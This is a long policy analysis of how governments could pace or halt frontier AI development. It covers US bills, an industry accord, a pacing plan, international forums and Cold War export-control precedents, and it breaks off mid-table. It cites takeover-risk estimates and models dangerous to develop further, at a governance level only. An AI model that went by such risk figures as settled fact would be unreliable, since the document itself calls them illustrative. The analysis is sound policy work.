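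On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

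None of those commitments would require B to stop because A had stopped. The accord could still help a later halt, since auditors who already know B's systems could immediately start checking whether B was complying with an order. If the signatories tried to turn the accord into a private agreement to pause, they would face the same Sherman Act problem again.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials order a halt. A stronger Californian law could reach most of A's domestic rivals, because so many are headquartered there. AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some kinds of pacing. Lau, Frame and colleagues suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that states may move faster than Congress after Democrats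 won full control of six more state governments in November.

### Bills that would allow a halt

Three bills before Congress in 2026 would go beyond these powers.

| Bill | What would lead to a stop | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer named in the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary orders a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm | The company responsible for that system |
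| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The bill becomes law | Every developer of covered advanced models |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of the three on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development, deployment or internal use of a model after making a written finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's compute threshold is 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards this threshold, so a developer could not get below it by shifting compute from pretraining to those stages.

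Provisional orders would last about 45 days and final ones up to 90 days, with renewals, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A company that broke an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill was not designed to stop a second lab from catching up while the first is suspended. Suppose Commerce suspends lab A's training on the day A's model becomes dangerous, and lab B needs 56 days to reach the same level. Until B gets close, its models may not present an imminent catastrophic risk. A 45-day provisional order against A would expire when B was still 11 days behind. If a 90-day final order followed, A would stop for 135 days in all, and B would have 79 days to go beyond A's level unless Commerce suspended B's work too. Even if Commerce stopped B as soon as it reached A's level, A would have lost its whole lead.

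The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which might let officials act a little before B caught up. But if A stopped voluntarily, the emergency power would not make B stop too. An amendment could let Commerce extend an order to any developer likely to reach the same capability before the order expired. Fathom (2026), an organisation that supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent, but its aim is to have companies fix weak safeguards early.

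The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because its orders apply to particular systems. It would at least make developers build in advance the means to slow down or switch off their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop A and B on the same day. It would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A would keep its lead over B, but nobody could say for how long. Setting up the department could easily take more than 39 weeks, and by then Developer D in China would have overtaken both.

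None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act among the proposals that the next Congress might take up. Bills that don't pass before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

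### A plan for pacing every American developer

AI Futures Project's plan, published in August 2026, would restrain all American frontier developers together, so it would not depend on one of them halting first. AI Futures Project would introduce the plan's four options roughly in order, starting with the simplest, but would choose only one of options 2 and 3.

1. **A temporary pause.** Every company must use all its compute to serve outside customers, or leave it idle. The companies keep earning money from existing models but can't train new ones.
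2. **Compute shares.** Each company must use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for building capabilities.
3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work will be, and the government sets a maximum.

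The first option is a stopgap. Companies could prepare training data before the pause for use afterwards, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. But A and B would still stop on the same day, and renting A's chips would give B only more capacity to serve customers.

Under the second option, auditors would check how each company uses its chips. The companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations, since either practice could turn serving customers into a source of training data.

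Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the plan requires companies to publish the work they do under their safety allowance. If B used its allowance to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with A. Publication could discourage useful work, because B may not want to test its best algorithms if the results will reveal them. The plan therefore lets companies keep some secrets, and it would start the safety share at about 5 per cent before raising it towards 25.

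Capping both companies at the same percentage lets the larger one use more chips. If A has a million chips and B has 400,000, a 5% cap would let A use 50,000 for building capabilities and B use 20,000. The cap would slow both companies but preserve A's advantage in compute. It would also reduce what B could gain from A's freed chips, since only one in twenty of them could go to capability work.

The third option is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would have little effect if AI contributed little to AI research, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself would have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

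AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if a government can run it well, because it restrains companies only when their work is dangerous. The group suggests, as an example, a limit of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 17 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 per cent. That is still lower than the 75 per cent chance of AI takeover that the group estimates for going at full speed. But the estimates are illustrative, and nobody has shown that assessors can measure such a risk to within a percentage point.

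The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all support immediate trials of moderate pacing.

They also believe the government could require pacing today with little preparation. That may be true in practice, but their plan doesn't identify a law that would authorise all four options. They cite the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. They also concede that some options, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress.

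### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Ferguson's remark about moats expresses a common suspicion that large developers want rules to keep competitors out. According to Clubic, David Sacks called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who are paid much less will want to work for the company they are judging, and that the money to match those salaries would probably come from the industry's own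 investors. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

But Karpf proposes that the government enforce the rules. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. His objection is therefore much stronger against a private agreement than against a statute. A law could fund evaluators through a levy on all developers and bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently assessed.

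Whether a halt protects the leading companies depends on its design. A capability limit lets smaller developers catch up, while stopping everyone on the same day keeps the leaders ahead. If a government stops everyone at once, A will benefit however the rule is written, but the government can set conditions. It could refuse to restrict B until an independent evaluator had confirmed the danger that made A stop, and it could have B's restriction expire on a set date unless officials renewed it.

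### Could a president misuse the power?

A president could also use a halt to punish a company he dislikes or help one he favours. Even a short order could do lasting damage. If Commerce wrongly suspended A for 45 days, a rival six weeks behind would overtake it before the order expired.

The FRONTIER Act has some protections, including the written finding, the expiry dates and a requirement that courts move quickly. The best further protection would be to treat similar developers alike. AI Futures Project prefers compute shares to risk assessments here, because every company faces the same percentages and auditors can spot a favoured company breaking them. Bias in a risk assessment is harder to prove, since the assessment rests on someone's judgment.

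Equal treatment would also help with the second lab. If the law required Commerce to apply an order to every developer of comparable capability, officials could not single out A, and B could not exploit A's halt. The law would need an exception for dangers caused by one company's poor safeguards, and a hostile president might try to misuse it. Courts would need to see the evidence for treating that company differently.

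### President Trump's refusal to slow down

CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The most obvious objection to all these plans is that a president with this view won't order a halt, even if the law allows one.

His administration has been more flexible than he sounds. In June it restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a third. It seems willing to hold back particular releases on security grounds, which is some reason to think it would act on clear evidence of danger. A long industry-wide halt to training would be a much bigger step.

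Congress could try to overrule him. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every seat is filled and everyone votes. Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act, has a better chance of winning those votes than Sanders's ban does.

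Even then, the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to a Commerce Secretary whom Trump can dismiss. A law that required developers to stop at a fixed capability level would depend less on Trump, since they would have to stop even without an official's order. The executive branch would still have to enforce the law, unless Congress also let states or private parties sue.

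## Choosing the governments and the forum

An American law could stop Developer B but not Developer C, which is in an allied country and trails A by 20 weeks. A halt longer than 20 weeks therefore needs the cooperation of C's government too. Foreign governments can also help with shorter halts, because B sells its models abroad and because someone has to test how dangerous the models are.

### Hosts, markets and testers

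The government of the country where a second lab operates has the most control, since it can order the lab to stop training. A government with a large market can bar the lab's models from that market, but the lab can still train them and sell them elsewhere. A government with good evaluators can find out what a model can do. Its findings don't stop anyone by themselves, but they give other governments a reason to act.

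The United States hosts most of the likely second labs, so no group can do without it for long. France matters because Mistral is based there, and Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The European Union (EU), Japan and India have large markets. Britain is also strong in testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly eight times the budget of the American testing centre, which gets about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines could help to enforce a halt. Any halt of more than 39 weeks would also need China to take part, because Developer D works there.

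A willing government may lack the legal power to act, so the choice of partners also depends on the laws they already have.

### What the European Commission can do to a model

Few allied authorities have as much legal power over a foreign model as the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The Act covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 passed in 2023. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

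If the Commission had doubts about B's newest model, it could take these steps:

1. Demand documents and other information from B.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. Require B to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. Restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have B withdraw or recall it.
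5. Fine B up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

With a turnover of $40 billion, B could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion. The Act also gives the Commission some early warning, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold.

These powers fit a release halt much better than a training halt. The Commission can't order B to stop training a model that B has not yet put on the European market. A's halt alone wouldn't justify restricting B's model, because the Commission would need evidence about B. But if A stopped after finding a dangerous capability, the Commission would have good reason to check whether B's model had it too.

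The Commission may also have too little time. B is ahead of A for only the last 4 weeks of a 12-week halt, and an evaluation followed by talks with B about remedies could easily take longer. The Commission would have to start asking questions when A stopped, before B had anything new to sell.

### The G7 summit in June

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The group includes the countries that host B and, probably, C, so it is an obvious place to arrange a halt.

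G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed a way round the restrictions with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Under the plan, Washington would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models. Before the order, Anthropic had let health, power, water and other organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos for cyber defence.

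The allies first responded to an American halt by asking for the models back. They had a good reason, since they wanted them for defence against hackers, but in July only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

At a private lunch with the leaders on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. Altman wanted an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada agreed but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

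### France's working group

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, then proposed something more modest, a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*.

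An anonymous White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry.

On 20 October, after a virtual meeting of the ministers, France published a summary under its own name. It listed closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing of incident data and a possible high-level group only as matters for consideration. France plans to return to the talks in December. Until then, Le Hénanff wants to pursue the idea in Europe with INESIA, the French institute that evaluates AI, and the computing research institute Inria.

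Even if Washington had agreed, the group could not have stopped B. But it could have carried out the third step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme by telling every member within days that A's model had failed a test. The American refusal is therefore better evidence of Washington's attitude to joint institutions than of its willingness to stop a dangerous model, which it had shown in June.

### From the Carolina Principles to a Manchester Compact

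The Group of 20 (G20) also includes China, India, Brazil, Russia and other large economies. In September its members unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, an American text that discourages new controls. The principles urge governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider what would be lost by delaying a useful product, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. They are not binding, and the leaders are due to adopt them in Florida in December. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) had reported that a White House official planned to press members not to create new AI regulators.

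The wording leaves some room for a halt. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes a clause that recommends existing sectoral rules "where appropriate" and new regulation for problems those rules can't address. No existing sector regulator supervises frontier training runs, so a government could argue that they need new regulation. Some participants in the meeting wanted more. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), and Hassabis asked for safety tests.

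Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

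- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise and promised that it would publish proposed international standards before the Florida summit. None of the guardrails would require B to stop when A does, though the third would make it easier to confirm that B had stopped.

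The timetable is the larger problem. The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If A had begun a halt on 1 December 2026, it would have been idle for almost 52 weeks by then, and B, C and D would all have overtaken it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait that long.

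A Politico analysis, published in Greek by Enikos, describes a two-stage approach that some in the British government favour. The G20 would first agree technical standards, which the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The Florida summit has no separate session on technology, and a former British G20 negotiator expects detailed talks only in 2027. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years. One official therefore recommended something close to a "coalition of the willing", like the group of countries supporting Ukraine, which has worked for nearly two years on post-war security arrangements that are not yet in place.

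Early standards could still be useful even if the G20 never signs anything, because AISI's proposals could supply a first version of the common test for restarting A and B.

### Market access and the middle powers

In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa should act with the EU's members without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Together, these countries would require testing before release and independent audits as conditions of access to their markets. They would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and agree on red lines for frontier development. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

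The group could extend a condition on market access to halts by refusing any new model that went beyond A's level while A was stopped for safety reasons. Suppose B earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in these countries. Losing those sales for 12 weeks would cost B about $2.3 billion. If B expected to gain more than that by overtaking A, it would give up the markets for 12 weeks and carry on. If the group kept B's new models out for a full year after a breach, the cost could reach $10 billion, and B would have much more reason to stop.

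Those sums hold only if the countries stay together. Their customers would lose access to B's best models, and B could offer early access to the first government to drop the condition. Washington might treat the condition as a trade barrier and retaliate. The condition would also do little to limit training for internal use, since B needs no foreign customers for that.

LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A halt that began on 1 December 2026 would have lasted 26 to 30 weeks by then, long enough for C to overtake A but not D.

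### How the forums compare

Another possible forum is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which national AI institutes began working together in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The institutes can run joint tests and compare methods, but they can't give orders to a company.

| Forum | Speed | Rivals it could reach | Ability to bind them |
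|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of host governments | Days or weeks, if their laws are ready | B and C | Strong, through each member's own law |
| G7 | Weeks to months | B and C | None directly; members must act at home |
| Network of AI institutes | Fast for tests, with no power to decide | Any developer that gives access | None |
| G20 | About a year for a compact | B, C and D | None directly; needs American and Chinese consent |
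| Middle powers | At least six months | C, if its host joins, and foreign sales by B and D | Strong over sales, weak over training |

A small group is best for the halt itself. It would need the United States and C's government, with Britain to run tests and the EU to watch the market. The wider forums are better for work that can start before a halt, such as agreeing on tests. A G7 or G20 declaration could also make a halt easier for a government to defend at home, but the order that stops a company still has to come from national or EU law.

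A small group also has a weakness, because it may misjudge who is close to the frontier and leave out a country that turns out to host the second lab. The group should therefore let others join quickly, and an institute such as AISI could tell it when a new developer was nearing the frontier.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps for building such arrangements. First, every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for others.

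Each step makes the next easier. Evaluators who already work inside A and B can confirm that both have stopped. An agreement among democracies would then cover A, B and C, and A would keep its lead for up to 39 weeks while governments negotiated with China. Amodei also has a strategic reason for the order. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says that governments and companies needn't follow the order strictly, and some verification work with China could start early.

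Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a broader coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend each other. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and encourage other countries to meet its standards and join by making membership more attractive and staying outside less so. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could not force C to stop if C's government changed its mind.

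The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that democracies weaken their claim to write the rules when they build institutions to exclude others. It also argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance can't end at the coalition's border. The institute proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. Beijing's reaction gives some support to the worry about exclusion. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook".

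This is a serious objection to combining a halt with a campaign to keep chips from China, because the campaign gives China a reason to distrust the halt. It is a weaker objection to starting with democracies, because A, B and C are the three leading developers in the hypothetical case and a United Nations process would probably take longer than most halts. A small group could also leave the third step open by publishing its tests and membership conditions from the start.

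Some Europeans dislike the second step for another reason. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that Anthropic's first step binds Anthropic, while the other two bind its competitors. It questions whether keeping an AI agent inside a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of technology, and favors certified containment, fast incident reporting and full liability for negligence instead. Better containment would have helped against the summer's break-ins, but it would do less about a model that is dangerous to develop further, because a rival with poor containment could still build the same model.

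Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a sort of cartel of the largest companies, all of them American. Critics in the United States have made the same complaint, but an allied government will hear it from its own industry, and may want to choose its own evaluator to confirm the reason for the halt.

### Washington's resistance

The United States hosts most of the leading AI developers, and its government does not want binding coordination, which is an obstacle to all these plans. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. His administration has made competition with China a priority and sees new international bodies as a burden on American companies.

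In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that the two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He said they already had good reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability and customers don't want unpredictable products. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

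Sacks is right that each company can stop on its own, and that may be enough if the halt is shorter than A's lead over B. His argument fails for longer halts unless B stops too, and an agreement between them could break antitrust law, which he does not want to suspend. He also assumes that no other company is close, which Google's gains in November make doubtful.

The resistance may not last. The White House asked France to wait for its own assessment, which is not a final refusal, and in June it was willing to discuss access with allies. Most American voters also disagree with the president. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Wiblin expects the president's veto to block a strong standalone bill but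 thinks Congress could attach measures to must-pass bills.

Allies have some bargaining power. The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security as saying that the administration feels growing urgency to keep the rest of the world using American technology as Chinese models improve. If Washington wants allies to depend on American AI, those allies can ask for a say in how Washington responds to dangerous models.

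### What allies could do without the United States

The other six G7 countries could create France's working group without the United States and leave a seat open for it. They could share incident reports immediately, and AISI and INESIA could divide the testing. Access would be harder because AISI depends largely on developers' cooperation. The Commission, however, can demand information about models on the European market. A joint team could use AISI's experience and the Commission's legal powers if Britain and the EU agreed on how to handle confidential material.

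The allies could also prepare for a voluntary halt by A. They could agree in advance to examine B's next model during the 8 weeks before B caught up, and to keep buying A's existing models in the meantime. The purchases would protect some of A's revenue and make it more willing to stop. But B would continue training, and only the US federal government or a state government could stop it.

An alliance without the United States can delay B's sales and reduce A's losses from halting, but it can't preserve A's technical lead. It would help most if the danger came from customers misusing a model, and least if the model was dangerous inside the company.

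### Why an ally might welcome the halt

Allied governments' goals differ from A's. Several want their own companies to catch up, and a halt in America gives those companies time to do so. The table shows where C would stand after 12 weeks, depending on who stopped.

| Who halts for 12 weeks | C compared with A | C compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 weeks behind | 12 weeks behind |
| A and B | 8 weeks behind | Level |
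| A, B and C | 20 weeks behind | 12 weeks behind |

C gains most if both American developers stop and it continues. Its government could sincerely praise the American halt as a victory for safety while hoping that nobody asks C to join. If C did not join, the US government would have restrained B partly for C's benefit, and B's lawyers would complain about this in Washington.

National independence is another motive, and the June suspension strengthened it. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off Fable, and says many of them urged their governments to act. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) warns that friendly countries will build alternatives if Washington can cut off access abruptly. According to The Week's *What can Andy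 Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the commentator Tom Ough has suggested that Britain build on downloadable models and massively expand its data centres to narrow the gap with the United States and China.

Catching up would take longer than a 12-week halt, however. Mistral was almost eight months behind by the 2025 estimate, so it would still have been well behind afterward. An ally without a lab near the frontier gains little from a halt and may lose a tool its hospitals or power companies need. If C did catch up, its own country would also face whatever danger had made A stop.

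An ally's view therefore depends on whether it has a company that could profit. Japan might help to test models or restrict sales without giving up much. C's government would give up a chance to make its country less dependent on the United States. Guaranteed access to American models might persuade it to accept that, but after June it would want the Commerce Department to be unable to cancel the guarantee in one evening.

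## Getting allies to stop their own firms from filling the gap

Since the early Cold War, governments that refused to sell something dangerous have asked their allies not to sell it either. Some allies complied for decades and others for a few months. In 1982, four European governments backed companies that ignored such a request.

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) gives the US Congress two reasons for coordinating export controls with allies. The controls work better if the buyer can't get the goods elsewhere, and they cost exporters less if foreign competitors can't take the business. Both reasons apply to a halt, with Developer C as the foreign competitor.

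### From a refusal to a consultation

Three groups of supplier countries have a no-undercut rule, which requires a member to consult before it approves a sale that another member has refused. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods. None of the groups is based on a binding treaty, and members carry out the rules through their own export laws.

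Suppose a laboratory that may be working on weapons wants a fermenter, and that countries X and Y both belong to the Australia Group. The rule would work like this:

1. X refuses to license the sale and sends the other members a denial notice.
2. The laboratory turns to a company in Y, which asks its own government for a licence.
3. Y finds X's notice and checks whether the two sales are "essentially identical".
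4. If they are, Y consults X before granting a licence.
5. Y makes its own decision, and may approve the sale even if X still objects.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) treat two equipment sales as essentially identical if the buyer is the same and the equipment has the same or similar specifications and performance. The duty to consult ends when the refusal expires or the government that refused the sale withdraws it. The duty also doesn't cover "catch-all" refusals, which governments use to stop suspicious sales of goods not on the group's control list. A similar exception in an AI agreement would be a serious gap, because a new and dangerous capability may not be on any list.

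The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dates its version of the rule to a meeting in Warsaw in 1992. Members had learned that a country had secretly pursued nuclear weapons by buying industrial equipment that the existing guidelines did not cover. They extended the guidelines to such equipment and agreed that, before approving a sale another member had refused, they would consult that member. The group still does not decide on licences collectively, and neither does the MTCR, whose members meet in Paris every month to exchange information.

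The published rules are vague about timing. The Australia Group's text sets no deadline for X and Y to finish their consultation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) contain only a general duty to consult "as necessary and appropriate", along with an instruction to consider whether someone has already refused the buyer.

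### The Wassenaar Arrangement's weaker rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, has firmer deadlines but requires less of its members. Its *Initial Elements* (1996, as amended up to 2002) don't oblige a country to refuse a sale because another member has refused it. A country can approve such a sale without consulting the one that refused, and only has to tell the members afterwards.

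| | Three groups with a no-undercut rule | Wassenaar, for more sensitive dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|
| X reports its refusal | Yes, with no fixed deadline as of 2002 | Preferably within 30 days, and within 60 at most |
| Y consults X before approving | Yes | No |
| Y reports its approval | No, as of 2002 | Preferably within 30 days, and within 60 at most, if X refused in the past three years |

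Applied to AI, Wassenaar's rule would give A's government almost no protection. C's government could let C pass the level where A stopped and wait 60 days before telling anyone. By then, C might already have used the new model to start developing the next one.

### How well members kept to the rules

The best check on these rules is an old but detailed report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Nonproliferation* (2002) examined all four groups and found that outsiders couldn't tell whether members were obeying the no-undercut rules, because the three groups that had such a rule didn't collect information on approved sales. A State Department official replied that members policed themselves and that the policy depended on trust.

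Many refusals also went unreported. In one group 45 per cent of members had never reported a refusal, and in another 65 per cent never had. Some may have had nothing to report. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, quietly discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, so there was no formal refusal to report. The United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals, arguing that it had denied those licences for other reasons.

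Reports were often slow too. Wassenaar's members met their deadlines only about 36 per cent of the time, although its secretariat objected that the records were incomplete. The chair of one group told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another seller. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had an electronic system, took an average of two days to pass on notices, while the MTCR sent them on paper once a month.

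Even so, experts told GAO that the groups had done some good. The MTCR helped to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, among other places, though governments were also applying other pressure at the time. A rule that only obliges members to talk can evidently be useful, but it has little force against a determined member. When Russia exported nuclear fuel to India, which the United States called a breach of Russia's commitments, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no direct way to stop it.

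These groups decide by consensus, so they depend on members staying on reasonable terms. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the MTCR, and decisions have become harder to reach since Russia's invasion in 2022, according to SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

### CoCom's veto

During the Cold War, American allies accepted a much stricter rule. By January 1950 the United States, Britain, France and six other European countries had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Japan, Australia and most of NATO later joined.

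CoCom had no treaty and no means of enforcement. But a member that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive goods to a communist country had to ask the others for a "general exception", and was not supposed to go ahead if any of them objected. The United States asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most, which Casey says its partners noticed.

Members accepted this partly because they learned what everyone else was doing. Casey quotes a historian of CoCom who thought its meetings kept each government up to date on what the others would embargo, so that each could judge whether its own sacrifice was worthwhile. In an assurance game, such knowledge can be enough to keep everyone from racing.

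Secrecy also helped. CoCom's existence was secret until 1953, and it never published its lists, so European governments could take part without defending the embargo to voters or provoking the Soviet Union. An AI halt that customers can see would be harder to keep secret, but governments could still consult in private.

CoCom's veto covered only goods that every member had agreed to list, and members often disagreed about what to list. The Americans often wanted a total embargo, and their exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. European countries depended more on this trade, and after a few years of unity during the Korean War they pressed CoCom to shorten its lists. From then on, CoCom mostly controlled goods with clear military uses. An AI veto would probably need a similarly short list of dangers.

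### The grain embargo of 1980

The grain embargo is the best-documented case of a government stopping its own sales and asking competitors not to replace them. On 4 January 1980, eight days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter limited the Soviet Union to the 8 million tons of American grain a year that an existing agreement guaranteed. The Soviet Union had permission to buy 25 million tons that year, so Carter blocked 17 million.

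Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, sent representatives to Washington on 12 January. According to Cochrane's *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR* (1980), all except Argentina agreed not to "directly or indirectly replace" the blocked grain. The table uses his figures for Soviet grain imports from January to June 1980, in millions of tons.

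| Supplier | Expected without the embargo | Estimated imports | Difference |
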